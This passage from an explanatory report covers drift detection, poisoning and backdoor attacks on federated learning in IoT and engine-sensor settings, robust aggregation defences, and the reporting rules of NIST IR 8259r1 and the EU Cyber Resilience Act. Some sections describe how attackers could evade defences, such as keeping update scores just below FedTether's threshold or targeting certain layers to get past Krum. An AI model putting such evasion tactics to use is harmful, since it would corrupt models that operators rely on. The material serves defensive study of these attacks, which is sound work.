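| Those the model was least sure about | 0.1% | 0.885 |

Azizi and colleagues conclude that drift detectors are better for deciding how much to label than for choosing which examples to label. The first two rows are weak evidence for this, because random sampling used nearly four times as many labels. Comparing the third and last rows is fairer, and random sampling wins only narrowly there. For a small team, the more useful result is that labeling 0.1% of the traffic, or about 33 examples a week, kept the score near 0.9.

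The drift detector was poor at picking out the individual flows that the model got wrong. It flagged 77% of them, but also about half of the flows the model got right, partly because devices kept behaving in new but harmless ways. The study used one laboratory and one type of traffic, so results may differ in homes with other devices.

### Training a shared model without collecting the data

Federated learning lets devices or sites train a shared model while their raw data stay where they are. In each round, a server sends out the current model. Each participant trains it on local data and returns the changes to its parameters. In the standard method, federated averaging, the server then computes

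new parameter = old parameter + Σ (nᵢ / n) × changeᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of examples participant i used and n is the total. The arrangement saves bandwidth and protects privacy, but not completely, since *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of ten simulated industrial sites, warns that the updates can reveal properties of a site's data.

When training data stays on the devices, the server can't check it for poison, as a team can with a central dataset. One faulty or hijacked device can do a lot of damage. Suppose ten devices have equal amounts of data, nine send a change of 1 and one sends 100. The mean is (9 × 1 + 100) / 10, or 10.9, but the median is 1.

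*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) describes the usual robust replacements for the mean. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, which also gives 1 in the example. Krum treats each device's whole update as a point and keeps the one closest to its neighbours, while multi-Krum keeps several and averages them.

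Each method fails if attackers control enough devices. If three of the ten devices send 100, the other seven send 1, and the server trims only one value from each end, the trimmed mean is (6 × 1 + 2 × 100) / 8, or about 26. The median is still 1, but it fails once attackers control more than half of the devices.

### Honest devices that look like attackers

Suppose eight devices in a mild climate send 1 and two honest devices in a desert send 5. The mean is 1.8 but the median is 1, so a shared model updated with the median learns nothing about pumps in the desert. Two attackers who sent 5 would produce the same numbers, so no averaging rule could distinguish the two cases.

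Al-Masri measured both problems with ten simulated clients whose data differed widely, three of them malicious. The table gives the final accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10%:

| Method | Small changes hidden among honest ones | Reversed changes | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68% | 55% | 9% |
| Median | 49% | 47% | 71% |
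| Trimmed mean | 59% | 47% | 10% |
| Multi-Krum | 39% | 55% | 73% |
| FedTether | 69% | 60% | 72% |

Random noise, which a broken device could also produce, ruined the plain average. Multi-Krum resisted the noise but did worst against the hidden attack, presumably because it kept the attackers' normal-looking updates and dropped unusual but honest ones.

FedTether, Al-Masri's own method, reduces the weight of updates that are extremely far from the median. An update with a distance score of up to 3 keeps its full weight, but a score of 4 cuts the weight to 14% and a score of 5 cuts it to 2%. An attacker who knows the rule could keep their scores just below 3. Al-Masri argues that having to stay below 3 limits the harm they can do, but didn't test attackers who adapt or work together.

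These were photographs, and sensor data might behave differently. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) used simulated sensor data from the engines of four operators, some with one kind of fault and some with two. Even when all four operators were honest, plain averaging was barely better than each operator training alone. Giving each operator its own final layers on top of a shared network closed about 70% of the gap between training alone and pooling all the data.

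Mitra and colleagues then had one operator plant a backdoor that hid engine faults. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked 94.9% of the time and didn't measurably change accuracy on normal data. Separate final layers gave no protection by themselves, but combining them with Krum reduced the attack's success rate to 2.8% and slightly lowered accuracy.

Krum was also the only method tested that withstood two colluding operators out of four. That result may not carry over to other attacks. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 participants when f are malicious, so it doesn't cover even one attacker among four. Mitra and colleagues expect that an attacker who targeted only certain layers of the network could get past Krum.

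Results on IoT traffic are also mixed. In *PVBRF-ID*, multi-Krum systematically excluded unusual sites. The paper's own method kept them when the researchers set a suitable limit on update size, but it let backdoors through and resisted attacks less well than multi-Krum when 30% of sites were malicious. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) tested 20 clients on N-BaIoT data at an attack rate of 50%. Under an untargeted attack, its model reached 96.7% accuracy but an F1 score of only 0.84, so it probably did much worse on some kinds of traffic than on others.

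Before excluding a device, the operator should compare it with devices in similar conditions. If every sensor in the desert sends similar changes, the climate is the likely cause, and the desert sites may need their own final layers or their own model. The operator should also test the shared model on each group separately.

### What the rules for device makers add

NIST IR 8259 Revision 1, by Fagan and colleagues, is NIST's current starting point for makers of IoT products. NIST released it on April 20, 2026, to replace the 2020 version. The guidance is voluntary and recommends nine activities, six mainly before sale and three after. The activities include planning customer support, maintaining security until the end of a product's life, and deciding what to tell customers.

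The guidance applies to the whole product, including its phone apps, gateways and cloud services, so it can cover a model that runs on the sensor or in the maker's cloud. But the nine activities concern cybersecurity, and none specifically involves measuring whether a model's predictions are still right. A maker could follow them all and still sell a vibration sensor whose model becomes less accurate every year.

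The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers hardware and software with digital elements. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, as Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, explain, but the reporting duties came first. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that they began on September 11, 2026. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the time limits:

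| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

The reporting duties also cover products that were already on the market, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adds that these duties continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, whereas the duty to handle vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period. A manufacturer may therefore have to report an attack on an old camera whose vulnerabilities it no longer has to fix.

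A manufacturer's duty to report a problem with an AI model depends on the cause. Ordinary drift is neither a vulnerability nor a security incident, so a sensor that misses failures because of a new type of bearing wouldn't require a report. But if an intruder exploits a flaw in the update system to install an altered model, the manufacturer would probably have to report it.

It is less clear whether poisoned federated learning must be reported. According to TechTarget, severe incidents include the compromise of sensitive data and the introduction of malicious code. A few hijacked sensors that send false updates might change the shared model without doing either, although the flaw used to hijack them could still be reportable. The 24-hour limit, like the AI Act's time limits, starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, which may take years with a hidden backdoor.
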